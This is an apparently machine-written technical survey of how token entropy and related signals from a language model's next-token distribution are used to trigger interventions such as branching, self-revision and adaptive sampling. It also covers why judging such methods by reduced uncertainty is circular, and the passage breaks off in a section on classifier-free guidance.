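# Token-level uncertainty as a trigger for intervening in language model generation, and how to evaluate it without circularity

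## The next-token distribution and the signals computed from it

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Before writing each one, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Sometimes nearly all of the probability is on one candidate, and sometimes it is spread over dozens. Measuring this spread takes little computation, and researchers have used it to decide when to intervene. A program monitors the probabilities and, when they are widely spread, pushes the model's internal state in some direction, tries several continuations, looks up a document, has a larger model write the next words, or stops. Running a compute-heavy step at one token in twenty takes far less computation than running it at every token, and the uncertain tokens seem like the natural places to run it.

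Intervening at uncertain tokens often makes a model less uncertain, but this can happen without its answers improving. A researcher who judges the method by the model's uncertainty would then report a success even though the answers were no better. Both the trigger and this evaluation use quantities computed from the next-token distribution, which is the set of probabilities the model assigns to every possible next token given the text so far.

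### How a model arrives at a token

The set of tokens a model can write is its vocabulary, which usually has between tens of thousands and a few hundred thousand entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one number for each entry, the logit $z_i$, and a higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

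Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. At $T = 1$, the distribution is the one the model learned in training. A lower temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.

A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, and many systems sample from a shortened list. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most probable tokens that together hold a given share of the probability (OpenAI, *Create a model response*). *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), which branches at uncertain tokens to train reasoning models, uses both, with k = 20 and p = 0.7. The model adds the chosen token to the text before computing the next distribution, so one choice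 can alter every distribution after it.

### Entropy and the other signals

Software usually works with log-probabilities ("logprobs") instead of probabilities. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* defines a logprob as the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave a token. It is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

The most common measure of spread is token entropy. At position $t$, with vocabulary $V$,

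$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p_t(v)\,\ln p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln |V|$, when every token is equally likely. Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ converts it to bits.

Suppose a model has two candidates for the next token, each with probability 0.5. The entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. If one candidate keeps its 0.5 but fifty tokens share the other half equally, at 0.01 each, the entropy rises to $0.5 \ln 2 + 50 \times 0.01 \times \ln 100 \approx 2.65$ nats. Exponentiating the entropy gives the effective number of candidates, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would have the same entropy. This is 2 in the first case and about 14 in the second.

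The top-token probability, the simplest alternative to entropy, is 0.5 in both cases and so does not distinguish them. The margin, which is the probability of the leading token minus that of the runner-up, does distinguish them but ranks them in the opposite order from entropy. The even split has a margin of 0, which counts as maximally uncertain, while the scattered distribution has a margin of 0.49. A program that intervenes when the margin is small would therefore act at the even split and not at the scattered distribution, while a program that intervenes when entropy is high could do the reverse. A paper that uses "uncertain" therefore needs to state which of these measures it computed.

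Surprisal is minus the log-probability of the token that the decoding rule picked, $s_t = -\ln p_t(x_t)$. In the scattered example, the leading token has a surprisal of 0.69 nats and each of the fifty others has 4.61. Entropy is the average surprisal over all the tokens the model might pick, weighted by their probabilities. It can be computed before a token is picked, so a program that reacts to entropy can step in at that point, while one that reacts to surprisal has to go back and undo the choice.

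Perplexity summarises a whole passage of $n$ tokens by exponentiating the average surprisal:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} s_t\right)$$

*Entropy-Guided Loop* (Correa and de Matos, 2025) uses such signals to decide when a model should revise its own draft. It treats a perplexity near 1.0 as confidence and anything above 1.4 as a warning. A perplexity of 1.4 corresponds to a geometric mean token probability of about 0.71. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it can hide a single improbable one. If one token in a hundred has a surprisal of 4.61 and the model was certain of the other ninety-nine, the perplexity is only 1.05. The paper therefore also tracks the highest entropy at any single token. It also counts the tokens whose probability fell below 0.5, to catch drafts in which many tokens are mildly doubtful but none stands out.

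Between one token and a whole passage lies the window. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, a training method for reasoning models that take images as well as text, found single-token entropy noisy, since punctuation and function words often produce high values. They average it over $w$ consecutive tokens:

$$\bar{H}_{t:w} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+w-1} H_\tau$$

In their analysis, windows of four to eight tokens identified the important steps in reasoning better than single tokens, while windows of 16 to 32 diluted the signal. However, the window runs forward from $t$, so its value can't be computed until the model has written another $w - 1$ tokens. This delay is harmless in training, where the software can return to position $t$ and branch from there, but a system writing for a waiting user would have to withhold text or retract it.

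### What changes the number without changing the model

All of these signals depend on choices unrelated to what the model has learned. The table applies several such choices to the two example distributions. The even split gives 0.69 nats under all of them, while the scattered distribution gives values from 0.17 to 3.80 nats.

| How the entropy is computed | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and fifty of 0.01 |
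|---|---|---|
| All tokens, temperature 1 | 0.69 | 2.65 |
| All tokens, temperature 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| All tokens, temperature 2 | 0.69 | 3.80 |
| Top 20 tokens, the rest counted as zero | 0.69 | 1.22 |
| Top 20 tokens, rescaled to sum to one | 0.69 | 1.40 |
| Top 5 tokens, rescaled to sum to one | 0.69 | 0.37 |

Applying a temperature $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.5 this squares the probabilities, so the leading token in the scattered case rises from 0.5 to 0.98 and the fifty others share the remaining 0.02. The distribution that had the higher entropy at temperature 1 now has the lower one. Top-k and nucleus sampling have a similar effect if the program computes entropy after the cut, because the discarded tokens no longer count. Two groups can therefore publish different entropies for the same model and prompt, so a reader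 needs to know whether they measured entropy before or after applying these settings.

Entropy also depends on the vocabulary. Its maximum, $\ln |V|$, is 10.4 nats for 32,000 tokens and 11.9 for 150,000. Tokenization also affects where the uncertainty appears. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to "paracetamol" and "paroxetine". If each name is a single token, the entropy at that position is 0.69 nats. If both names begin with the token "par", the entropy there is zero and the 0.69 nats appear one token later. The model is equally uncertain about the drug in both cases, but in the second the average entropy per token is half as large and any intervention would trigger at a different position. Raw entropies from models with different vocabularies are therefore hard to compare.

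Truncation is the least visible of these choices. Much software returns log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens at each position, so researchers have to compute entropy from those. Cao and colleagues define their signal over the full vocabulary but compute it from the top 20 log-probabilities returned by vLLM, a widely used program for running models. They treat every other token as having zero probability. Correa and de Matos rescale the returned probabilities so that they sum to one. In the scattered example, the top 20 tokens hold 0.69 of the probability. The first procedure gives 1.22 nats and the second gives 1.40, while the true value is 2.65. Neither procedure can give more than $\ln 20$, or 3.00 nats, even when the true entropy is higher.

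With only five candidates, the error is large enough to reverse the order, so the scattered distribution looks more certain than the even split. The missing probability is one minus the sum of the returned probabilities, and knowing it puts bounds on the true entropy. If 0.31 is missing and no missing token can exceed 0.01, the true entropy must be at least 2.65 nats, and with a vocabulary of 150,000 it could be as high as 5.28. Truncation hardly matters when the leading tokens hold nearly all the probability, but it distorts the entropy most when the distribution is broad, which is also when a method that looks for high entropy is supposed to act. Cao and colleagues begin training with a branching threshold of 1.4 nats, which the scattered example would exceed on the full entropy but not on the entropy they compute.

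### What commercial interfaces return

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can read the whole next-token distribution, but users of a commercial service get only what its API returns. In December 2023, OpenAI's API returned the log-probability of each generated token and of up to five alternatives, according to *Using logprobs* (2023). OpenAI has since raised the limit to 20 and warns that the API may return fewer alternatives than requested.

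OpenAI has mostly withdrawn access to log-probabilities for its newest models. Its *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log-probabilities, temperature and top-p from their requests unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much the model deliberates before answering, is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so outsiders cannot get a token-level signal from either. Developers can still request log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna if they turn reasoning off.

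Google has also stopped returning log-probabilities for its newer models. According to the guide for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, developers can request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token, but only from older models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned log-probabilities but the two newer models did not. A reply said that this is intended and that they are "no longer returned for 3.X models". A forum reply is weaker evidence than documentation, but this one agrees with an error message that another developer posted in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, in which log-probabilities are listed as unsupported for the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*,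 a developer who moved to Google's newer Interactions interface reported finding no setting for them there either.

Computing full-vocabulary entropy therefore requires a model with downloadable weights, and so does altering a model's internal state. This helps explain why most experiments in this field use open models of roughly 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the models these vendors sell.

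### Tokens, answers and meanings

Token entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, which is often only loosely related to uncertainty about the answer, so high entropy does not necessarily mean that an error is coming. For example, if a model responds "Paris" half the time and "The capital is Paris" the other half, its entropy at the first token is 0.69 nats, even though both responses give the same answer.

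One can also define entropy over whole answers, by summing $-p(y)\ln p(y)$ over every complete text $y$ the model could write. For text sampled at temperature 1, this equals the expected sum of the token entropies. The average token entropy can still be misleading, because it can be low even when the answer depends on one uncertain token. For example, if a hundred-token answer has two equally likely options for one token near the start and no uncertainty elsewhere, its average token entropy is 0.007 nats, but the two options may lead to opposite conclusions.

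Semantic entropy, which Correa and de Matos credit to Kuhn and colleagues (2023), is a measure over meanings. The researcher samples several complete answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, adds up the probability in each group $c$, and computes the entropy over the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{c} P(c)\,\ln P(c)$$

For the two ways of saying "Paris" the result is zero. For the answer that forks towards opposite conclusions it is 0.69.

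An example from Correa and de Matos shows how much the grouping can matter. Their model, completing a sentence about whether artificial general intelligence will arrive by 2030, gives "likely" 28%, "unlikely" 25%, "possible" 20%, "uncertain" 15% and "improbable" 12%. The token entropy is 1.56 nats, above the 1.5 at which their system intervenes. But "unlikely" and "improbable" mean nearly the same thing. Counting them as one option lowers the entropy to 1.33, and the system would not have intervened if this threshold had been its only test.

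Semantic entropy requires several complete answers per question and a way to judge which of them agree. Token entropy is computed from the single pass the model already makes and has a value at every position, so most methods that intervene mid-sentence use it or a closely related measure.

### Signal, trigger, intervention, outcome measure

Every method of this kind has four parts. The signal is a number computed from the next-token distribution. The trigger, which papers often call a gate, is the rule for deciding whether to act, usually by comparing the signal with a threshold. The intervention is whatever happens to the generation when the trigger fires. The outcome measure is the quantity researchers use to judge the whole method, such as the share of correct answers.

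Correa and de Matos's system, run on OpenAI's 4.1-mini, computes perplexity, the highest token entropy and the number of low-confidence tokens over a finished draft. It intervenes if perplexity exceeds 1.4, the highest entropy exceeds 1.5 nats, or at least three tokens have low confidence. The model then receives its draft again, with a report that lists the uncertain tokens, the alternatives for each and a few words of context, and writes a revised answer. The main outcome measure is correctness, as judged by human raters.

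Cao and colleagues use the same components at the level of individual tokens, in training runs on Qwen3 models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Their signal is the truncated entropy at each token. The trigger is a threshold on that entropy, which falls from 1.4 to 1.0 nats during training, but the software never branches at tokens on a list of formatting tokens. When it branches, it samples several different next tokens and continues each one to a complete solution. They count correct answers on ten benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, and record how many tokens each solution took.

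The intervention rate is how often the trigger fires, normally given as the share of tokens at which the intervention applies. Correa and de Matos instead give a share of responses, 31%, because their trigger makes one decision per draft. The two rates are not comparable, since a system that acts on a third of its responses may be reacting to only a few tokens in each.

The outcome measure is what papers most easily confuse with the signal. Alongside the human ratings, Correa and de Matos report that their loop consistently reduced perplexity. But perplexity is one of the signals that trigger the loop, and the second pass shows the model the tokens that raised it. We would therefore expect perplexity to fall whether or not the revised answer is more correct, so only the human ratings bear on correctness.

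## What a spike in uncertainty does and does not indicate

High entropy is a useful trigger only if it marks places where intervening is worthwhile. When a model gives two candidates a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats in all three of these cases. In an answer about where two countries signed a treaty, the candidates are "Vienna" and "Paris", and only one is right. At the start of a proof, they are "Factor" and "Substitute", which open two methods that may both work. In the middle of an explanation, they are "since" and "because", and nothing later depends on the choice.

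A model's next-token distribution can have the same spread when it is choosing between two cities in an answer about a treaty, two methods for a proof, or two conjunctions. Entropy therefore doesn't distinguish a likely error from a choice between lines of reasoning or a free choice of wording. Continuing the text many times from each candidate token could separate these cases. The two cities would lead to different answers, the two methods to different proofs with perhaps different chances of success, and the two conjunctions to much the same text. Looking up the treaty would help, and trying both methods might help, but intervening on the conjunction would waste computation.

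### Forks in the reasoning

The main evidence that uncertain tokens include real forks comes from *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). It reports token entropies for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, solving problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of more than a million tokens sampled at temperature 1, about half had an entropy below 0.01 nats and only 20% exceeded 0.672 nats. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693 nats, so at four positions out of five the model had fewer than two effective candidates.

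They then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. Connecting words such as "however", "because" and "wait" had some of the highest averages, as did words that introduce an assumption, such as "suppose". Word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because they often come where the reasoning could go in several directions.

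The word list doesn't by itself show that high-entropy tokens are forks between lines of argument. "Since" and "because" are both on it, and the choice between those two is not a choice between lines of argument. Chen and colleagues treated much of the entropy at function words as noise, and SRGen, a method that intervenes at uncertain tokens, flags function words too. Finding out which tokens are forks would require continuing from each candidate and comparing the results. Wang and colleagues instead tested the high-entropy tokens as a group, in two experiments.

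In one experiment, they set the temperature separately for tokens above 0.672 nats and for all the others. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at those tokens gave much better scores than raising it elsewhere, which could turn the output into nonsense. Part of this contrast would appear even if no token were a fork. Lowering the temperature hardly changes a distribution that already puts 99.9% of its probability on one token. Raising it a lot at the low-entropy tokens puts wrong tokens in the middle of words and formulas, and there are four times as many of these positions. The drop in scores at low temperature is more informative, because taking the likeliest candidate more often should have had little effect if the uncertain tokens were all free choices of wording. However, long outputs at low temperature also tend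 to repeat themselves, which could lower scores too.

The other experiment changed how the models learn. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems, software checks the final answers, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed ones less likely. Normally every token contributes to this update. Wang and colleagues used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. They then compared the resulting models with ordinarily trained ones on six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question.

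| Base model | Accuracy, all tokens | Accuracy, top 20% | Difference in points | Mean response length, in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | +0.5 | 4,022 → 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | +3.0 | 4,752 → 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | +4.1 | 5,849 → 7,227 |

The largest gain was 11 points, for the 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. Training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse than ordinary training.

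The finding that four fifths of the tokens were dispensable is less surprising than it sounds, because about half of the tokens would have contributed almost nothing anyway. The update for a token $x$ depends on the gradient of $\ln p(x)$ with respect to the logits, which is $e_x - p$, where $p$ is the next-token distribution and $e_x$ is a vector with a 1 for the chosen token and zeros elsewhere. For about half of the tokens, the model gave the chosen token a probability near 1, so the two terms almost cancel. This doesn't explain why the larger models improved, and their improvement does suggest that many consequential choices are at high-entropy tokens.

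The evidence applies only indirectly to intervening while a model writes. It concerns where changing the probabilities improves results over thousands of training problems, and a group of tokens can matter on average even if most of them are choices between synonyms. The benefit also almost disappeared at 8 billion parameters, where the trained model gained half a point and wrote answers 37% longer. Most intervention experiments use models of that size or smaller.

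### Errors without a spike

A high-entropy trigger does not fire when the model is confident but wrong. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) collected such errors in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, using only questions that the model could answer correctly. They used open Mistral, Llama and Gemma models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and factual questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

They first asked each question plainly, once with greedy decoding and five times at a temperature of 0.5, and kept the questions that the model consistently got right. They then asked these questions again after a short preamble. In one version, the speaker sounds like a child who wants help with a school project. In the other, which contains deliberate spelling mistakes, a student called Alice asks questions of Bob, a weaker student who only needs to pass a test. If the model now answered wrongly with greedy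 decoding, they counted the answer as a hallucination despite knowledge. They discarded synonyms, near matches and other doubtful cases, which made up 10% to 45% of the apparent errors.

Finally, they checked how certain the model had been, using the probability of the first answer token, its margin over the runner-up, or semantic entropy. For each measure they needed a threshold to divide certain answers from uncertain ones. If $C$ is the certainty score, $H$ the set of wrong answers and $F$ an equally large set of right ones, they chose the threshold that minimises the number of misplaced answers:

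$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left( \sum_{h \in H} \mathbf{1}[C(h) > t] + \sum_{f \in F} \mathbf{1}[C(f) < t] \right)$$

Even at this threshold, between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations counted as certain, depending on the model and the measure. For the base version of Mistral-7B with the child preamble, the threshold on first-token probability was 0.5, and about 20% of the wrong answers exceeded it. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more. At a probability of 0.9, if one other token has the remaining 0.1, the entropy is 0.33 nats, about half the 0.672 cutoff for the top fifth of tokens by entropy in Wang and colleagues' data.

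Some of these errors also recurred when the preamble changed. For base Mistral on TriviaQA, of the questions that produced high-certainty hallucinations under at least one of the two preambles, 28% did so under both. The overlap for randomly chosen hallucinations was 5%.

Simhi and colleagues then tested the usual remedy of withholding an answer when certainty is low. They measured certainty by first-token probability, by the average unpredictability of sampled answers, and by the variety among those answers. Every version left a substantial share of hallucinations in place, and the one based on variety did worst. They plot these shares without stating the numbers. The result for first-token probability follows from the definitions, because the remedy uses the same kind of threshold that defined a certain answer and so lets through all of the hallucinations that this measure counts as certain,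 but the experiment also shows how common those hallucinations are.

The 10% to 40% is a share of errors that the preambles provoked, and ordinary use may produce a different mix of errors. The story about Alice and Bob has another problem, since a model that writes a confident wrong answer for Bob may be portraying a weak student well. The child preamble, which has no such character, also produced confident errors.

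*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, and counts an answer as confident if it expresses no doubt, whatever its token probabilities. The paper re-evaluates 14 methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations on two models and finds that the detectors flagged openly expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore score well largely by flagging answers such as "I'm not sure, but maybe...", which already warn the reader.

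They also divide confident errors into semantic illusions, where the model gives the right answer under some paraphrase, change of instruction or change of decoding settings, and confabulations, where it never does. The mitigation methods worked far better on semantic illusions. By this test, the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected are semantic illusions, because each model had answered the plain question correctly. Removing the preamble would have fixed them, but a trigger based on uncertainty would have missed the most confident ones.

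### Finding doubt and finding where help works

The opposite also happens, when a model is plainly unsure and the intervention achieves nothing. To decide whether to intervene at a point $x$, one needs the expected benefit:

$$b(x) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{intervene at } x) - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{continue from } x)$$

The benefit of an intervention is the probability of success with it minus the probability of success without it. High entropy may indicate that the model will probably fail if left alone, but it contains no information about what a particular intervention would do. If a problem is too hard for the model even with the intervention, both probabilities are near zero and so is the benefit, however high the entropy. The benefit can even be negative, because an intervention can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

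Failure is hard to predict from a model's confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination. A model that reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, where 0.5 is chance. In the studies of factual question answering that the paper reviews, confidence signals mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85.

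In one simulation, a model answered 25% of questions incorrectly, and its confidence signal had an AUROC of 0.71. Withholding the least confident answers until only 5% of the remaining ones were wrong also meant withholding 52% of the correct answers. That share is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it falls below 5% only from about 0.95. The exact percentages depend on the simulated data, which imitate one published calibration curve. The signals also mostly score whole answers rather than individual tokens, but a token-level trigger with a similar AUROC would also fire at many places where nothing is wrong.

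*Brief Is Better* (Qi, 2026) directly tested whether reasoning before answering improves accuracy. It used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model reads a request, chooses one of two to four software functions and fills in its arguments. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 44.0% of 200 tasks right when it answered immediately and 64.0% when it first wrote 32 tokens of reasoning. With 256 tokens of reasoning, accuracy fell to 25.0%. Reasoning is therefore an intervention that can help or harm, and a good signal would show when to use it.

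The signal was the entropy over the candidate functions, computed once per task before any reasoning, not at every token. Qi converted the model's logits for the first token of each function name into probabilities that sum to one.

Brief reasoning corrected 60 wrong answers, made 20 right answers wrong, and left the other 120 tasks unchanged. Mean initial entropy was lower for the corrected tasks (0.506) than for the ones reasoning made wrong (0.634), the opposite of what we would expect if uncertainty marked the tasks that need reasoning. The difference is about a third of a standard deviation, and a rank test gave p = 0.092, so it could well be chance. Even so, these results don't support reasoning more when initial entropy is high.

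Qi then simulated a rule that follows the observed direction, with the model reasoning briefly if entropy is below a threshold and answering immediately otherwise. The best threshold solved 64.0% of tasks, the same as always reasoning briefly. A hypothetical oracle that picks a successful option whenever there is one would solve 74.0%, or 148 of the 200 tasks. These are the 88 that the model solved without reasoning and the 60 that reasoning fixed.

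The counts show why this rule had such a difficult job. Answering immediately on some group of tasks $S$ recovers the broken answers in that group but loses the fixed ones, so the change in the number of correct answers is

$$20 \times P(S \mid \text{broken}) - 60 \times P(S \mid \text{fixed})$$

This is positive only if a broken task is more than three times as likely as a fixed one to fall in $S$. Such a set rarely exists when the means of the two distributions differ by a third of a standard deviation. Qi also chose the threshold on the same 200 tasks used to measure the rule's accuracy, which favors the rule. In general, the more often an intervention helps and the less often it harms, the better a signal has to be before selective use gives more correct answers than constant use. Selective use can still save computation.

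Qi attributes the failure partly to the entropy covering only the choice of function, while many tasks depend on the arguments. But brief reasoning reduced wrong choices of function from 30.5% of tasks to 1.5%, so most of its benefit came from improving the choice that the entropy does cover. Either the model was often fairly certain of the wrong function, or the entropy was a poor measure of its uncertainty.

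The measurement may be flawed because it uses only the first token of each candidate name. When all the names share that token, every candidate has the same logit, however strongly the model prefers one of them, and the entropy takes its highest possible value. In one example, two candidate names both begin with "kinematics" and the entropy is 0.69, which is $\ln 2$. In another, three names begin with "weather" and the entropy is 1.10, which is $\ln 3$. As with "paracetamol" and "paroxetine", the uncertainty appears one token later than the program measures it. Some of the high entropies in this experiment may therefore reflect how programmers name functions. The result counts against first-token entropy as a signal, but a measure taken over the full names might do better.

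An experiment with a signal that varies during generation had the same result. *Rollout Entropy Dynamics*, a personal blog post by jonahsamost, describes training Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems while a program tracked how sharply entropy changed from token to token. If the changes within a stretch of text exceeded a threshold, the program returned to the start of the stretch, sampled several continuations and kept the one with the smallest entropy changes. Every second solution was eligible for this intervention, and the rest served as a control group.

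The detector was somewhat able to identify failures, firing on 28.0% of the solutions that failed and 9.3% of those that succeeded. In 82% of the cases where the program intervened, the continuation it kept was less uncertain than the original. But this did not make the solutions more accurate, as 29.93% of the eligible solutions were correct, compared with 29.87% of the control group.

Later versions of the experiment suggest a reason. jonahsamost trained a small classifier on pairs of solutions to the same problem, one right and one wrong, to pick the wrong one from entropy alone. Its accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Entropy did help predict failure across different problems, probably because it tracks how hard a problem is. Every attempt at a hard problem is volatile, including the replacements that the program samples, so the detector can correctly predict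 a failure even though a fresh attempt is no more likely to succeed. This is one person's work with one model and a small classifier, and another way of processing the entropy might reveal more. But the untreated control group makes it a fairer test of whether intervening helps than many experiments that report only how well a signal predicts errors.

### Letting outcomes decide

One defense of entropy is that it doesn't have to predict benefit. It could be used only to choose places to try, with the results determining which attempts to keep. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle in a training method called recoverability-aware intervention learning (RAIL). RAIL chooses where a model should make additional attempts at a task while it learns to use tools such as a command line or a database.

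The training algorithm learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so it learns nothing from a group in which all succeed or all fail. For attempts that score 1 or 0, the variance of the scores is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, and this is greatest at one half. RAIL therefore counts an intervention as useful if it moves the group's success rate towards one half:

$$y = |\bar{R}_{\text{before}} - 0.5| - |\bar{R}_{\text{after}} - 0.5| - \text{cost}$$

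Here $\bar{R}$ is the average score of the group, and the last term is a small penalty for the extra attempts. Suppose four attempts have all failed, so the average is 0. If the program branches from some point in one of them and two of four new continuations succeed, the average rises to 0.25, and the gain is 0.25 before the penalty. If all four new continuations fail, the gain is negative and the program stops branching there.

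In the first phase, the program uses entropy to pick candidate points. At each point, it tries 4, then 8, then 12 continuations, as long as the results keep improving, and records every trial. A small neural network is then trained on these records to predict the gain from branching. In the second phase, the program branches only if the network's predicted gain exceeds a threshold.

Their data support the distinction between a model's uncertainty and the benefit of intervening. At 1,487 decision points in AgentBench-OS, a set of command-line tasks, entropy had a correlation of 0.01 with the actual gain, while the network's predictions reached 0.31. The figure for entropy probably understates its usefulness, because the plotted entropies appear to lie between about 0.8 and 1.0 on a normalised scale, which is too narrow a range to show much about the difference between high and low entropy.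 Entropy is also one of the network's inputs, and adding its average over all attempts at a task noticeably improved the network's decisions about when to branch. Even the network's correlation of 0.31 is modest, accounting for about a tenth of the variation in gain.

Starting from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, RAIL reached a 33.3% success rate on those command-line tasks. The better of two entropy-based branching methods reached 31.1%, with slightly more attempts per task. RAIL also varies the number of continuations and the sampling temperature, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from choosing better places to branch.

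Letting outcomes decide has two limitations. First, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a program which proposes only high-entropy points will miss confident errors that it could have recovered from. They accept this because trying every point would take too much computation. Second, the method depends on a grader. Each training task comes with a way to check the result, and even the trained network takes the success rate of earlier attempts at the same task as an input. A deployed model has no such score for a new question. Without a test suite or another independent check, the program has to choose between continuations without knowing which is correct, and choosing the least uncertain one relies again on the signal that the outcomes were supposed to overrule.

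## Interventions that change the next token or the model's internal state

When a program detects uncertainty, it can change how the model picks its next token while the model continues writing a single text. The program never compares finished continuations, so this method helps only if the change tends to favour better tokens.

The program can make this change by altering the list of candidates before sampling, adjusting the logits, or editing a hidden state, which is the vector that one layer of the network passes to the next. The entropy becomes available only after the last layer has run. The program can then change the candidates or logits immediately, but it must rerun part of the network for an edit to an earlier layer to affect the current token.

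### Changing how many candidates to keep

Nucleus sampling usually applies one cutoff p to a whole text. *REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the drawback with two places where entropy is high. When the model answers a question about a film's screenwriter, most of the candidate names are wrong, but when it starts a new sentence, nearly all the openings are acceptable. A low cutoff removes the wrong names but also many good openings, while a high cutoff keeps the good openings but also the wrong names.

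REAL sampling sets the cutoff separately at each token, using a forecast of how uncertain an infinitely large model would be. Chang and colleagues worked with Pythia, a family of open models that differ in size but learned from the same text. Larger Pythia models have lower entropy on average. If the entropy at some point in a text falls steeply with model size, a larger model would probably know what comes next. If it hardly falls, many continuations are probably acceptable. For each context $c$, they describe the entropy as a curve:

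$$e_c(s) = z_c + b_c\left(\frac{a_{c,0.5}}{x_c(s)^{0.5}} + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{a_{c,k}}{x_c(s)^k}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the logarithm of the number of parameters, $x_c(s)$ is a rescaled version of it, and none of the coefficients is negative. As $s$ grows, the fractions shrink and leave $z_c$, the asymptotic entropy. Subtracting $z_c$ from the entropy of the model in use, whose size is $s_N$, gives the residual entropy, and this sets the cutoff:

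$$p_c = \exp\left(-\frac{e_c(s_N) - z_c}{T}\right)$$

A higher value of the constant $T$, which is separate from the sampling temperature, allows more variety but reduces accuracy. The scattered distribution from earlier has one token at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01. With $T = 2$, if the tokens are screenwriters' names and an infinitely large model would be certain, the residual entropy is 2.65 nats and the cutoff is 0.27, so only the leading name is kept. If the tokens are ways to open a sentence and the asymptotic entropy is 2.60, the residual entropy is 0.05 and the cutoff is 0.98, so nearly all of them are kept.

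Running the family of models at every token would take far too long, so Chang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter network to predict the curve from the text alone. Running it beside the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model lengthened decoding by about 11%. The network is too small to store facts like how many screenwriters a film had, but it can learn that there are usually few right answers for a name and many for the start of a sentence.

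At $T = 1$, and under strong assumptions, the rule excludes every wrong token. Let $g$ be the total probability of the right tokens, and suppose that they are all more probable than any wrong one and already in the right proportions. Their average surprisal is then $z_c - \ln g$. The wrong tokens are less probable, so their average surprisal is at least as high, and the entropy of the whole distribution is at least $z_c - \ln g$. The residual entropy is therefore at least $-\ln g$, which means that at $T = 1$ the cutoff cannot exceed $g$ and no wrong token gets in. At $T = 2$ the cutoff can be as high as $\sqrt{g}$, which is 0.71 when $g$ is 0.5, so the argument no longer rules out wrong tokens. The assumptions also leave out the case where a wrong name is the most probable token. Shortening the list doesn't change the order of the candidates, so that name stays first.

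In the factuality test, the models continued sentences from a fact-checking dataset, and software compared the continuations with Wikipedia. At equal variety, REAL sampling produced more factual text than nucleus sampling. A rule that lowered the cutoff according to the model's own entropy did much worse than REAL. Replacing this entropy with the small network's prediction of it, without the extrapolation to infinite model size, recovered part of the difference, so some of REAL's benefit came from smoothing a noisy signal.

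Human raters compared continuations of 100 prompts. They preferred REAL sampling overall in 29.5% of comparisons and nucleus sampling in 17%, with the rest tied. On factuality alone, they preferred REAL sampling in 26% and nucleus sampling in 20.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### Guidance from a second prompt

To promote a candidate over the leading one, a program has to change the logits. One way is classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation that compares the model's predictions under two prompts. The program runs the model on the real prompt $c$ and on a negative prompt $\bar{c}$, which calls for something unwanted. It then combines the two predictions and rescales the result to sum to one:

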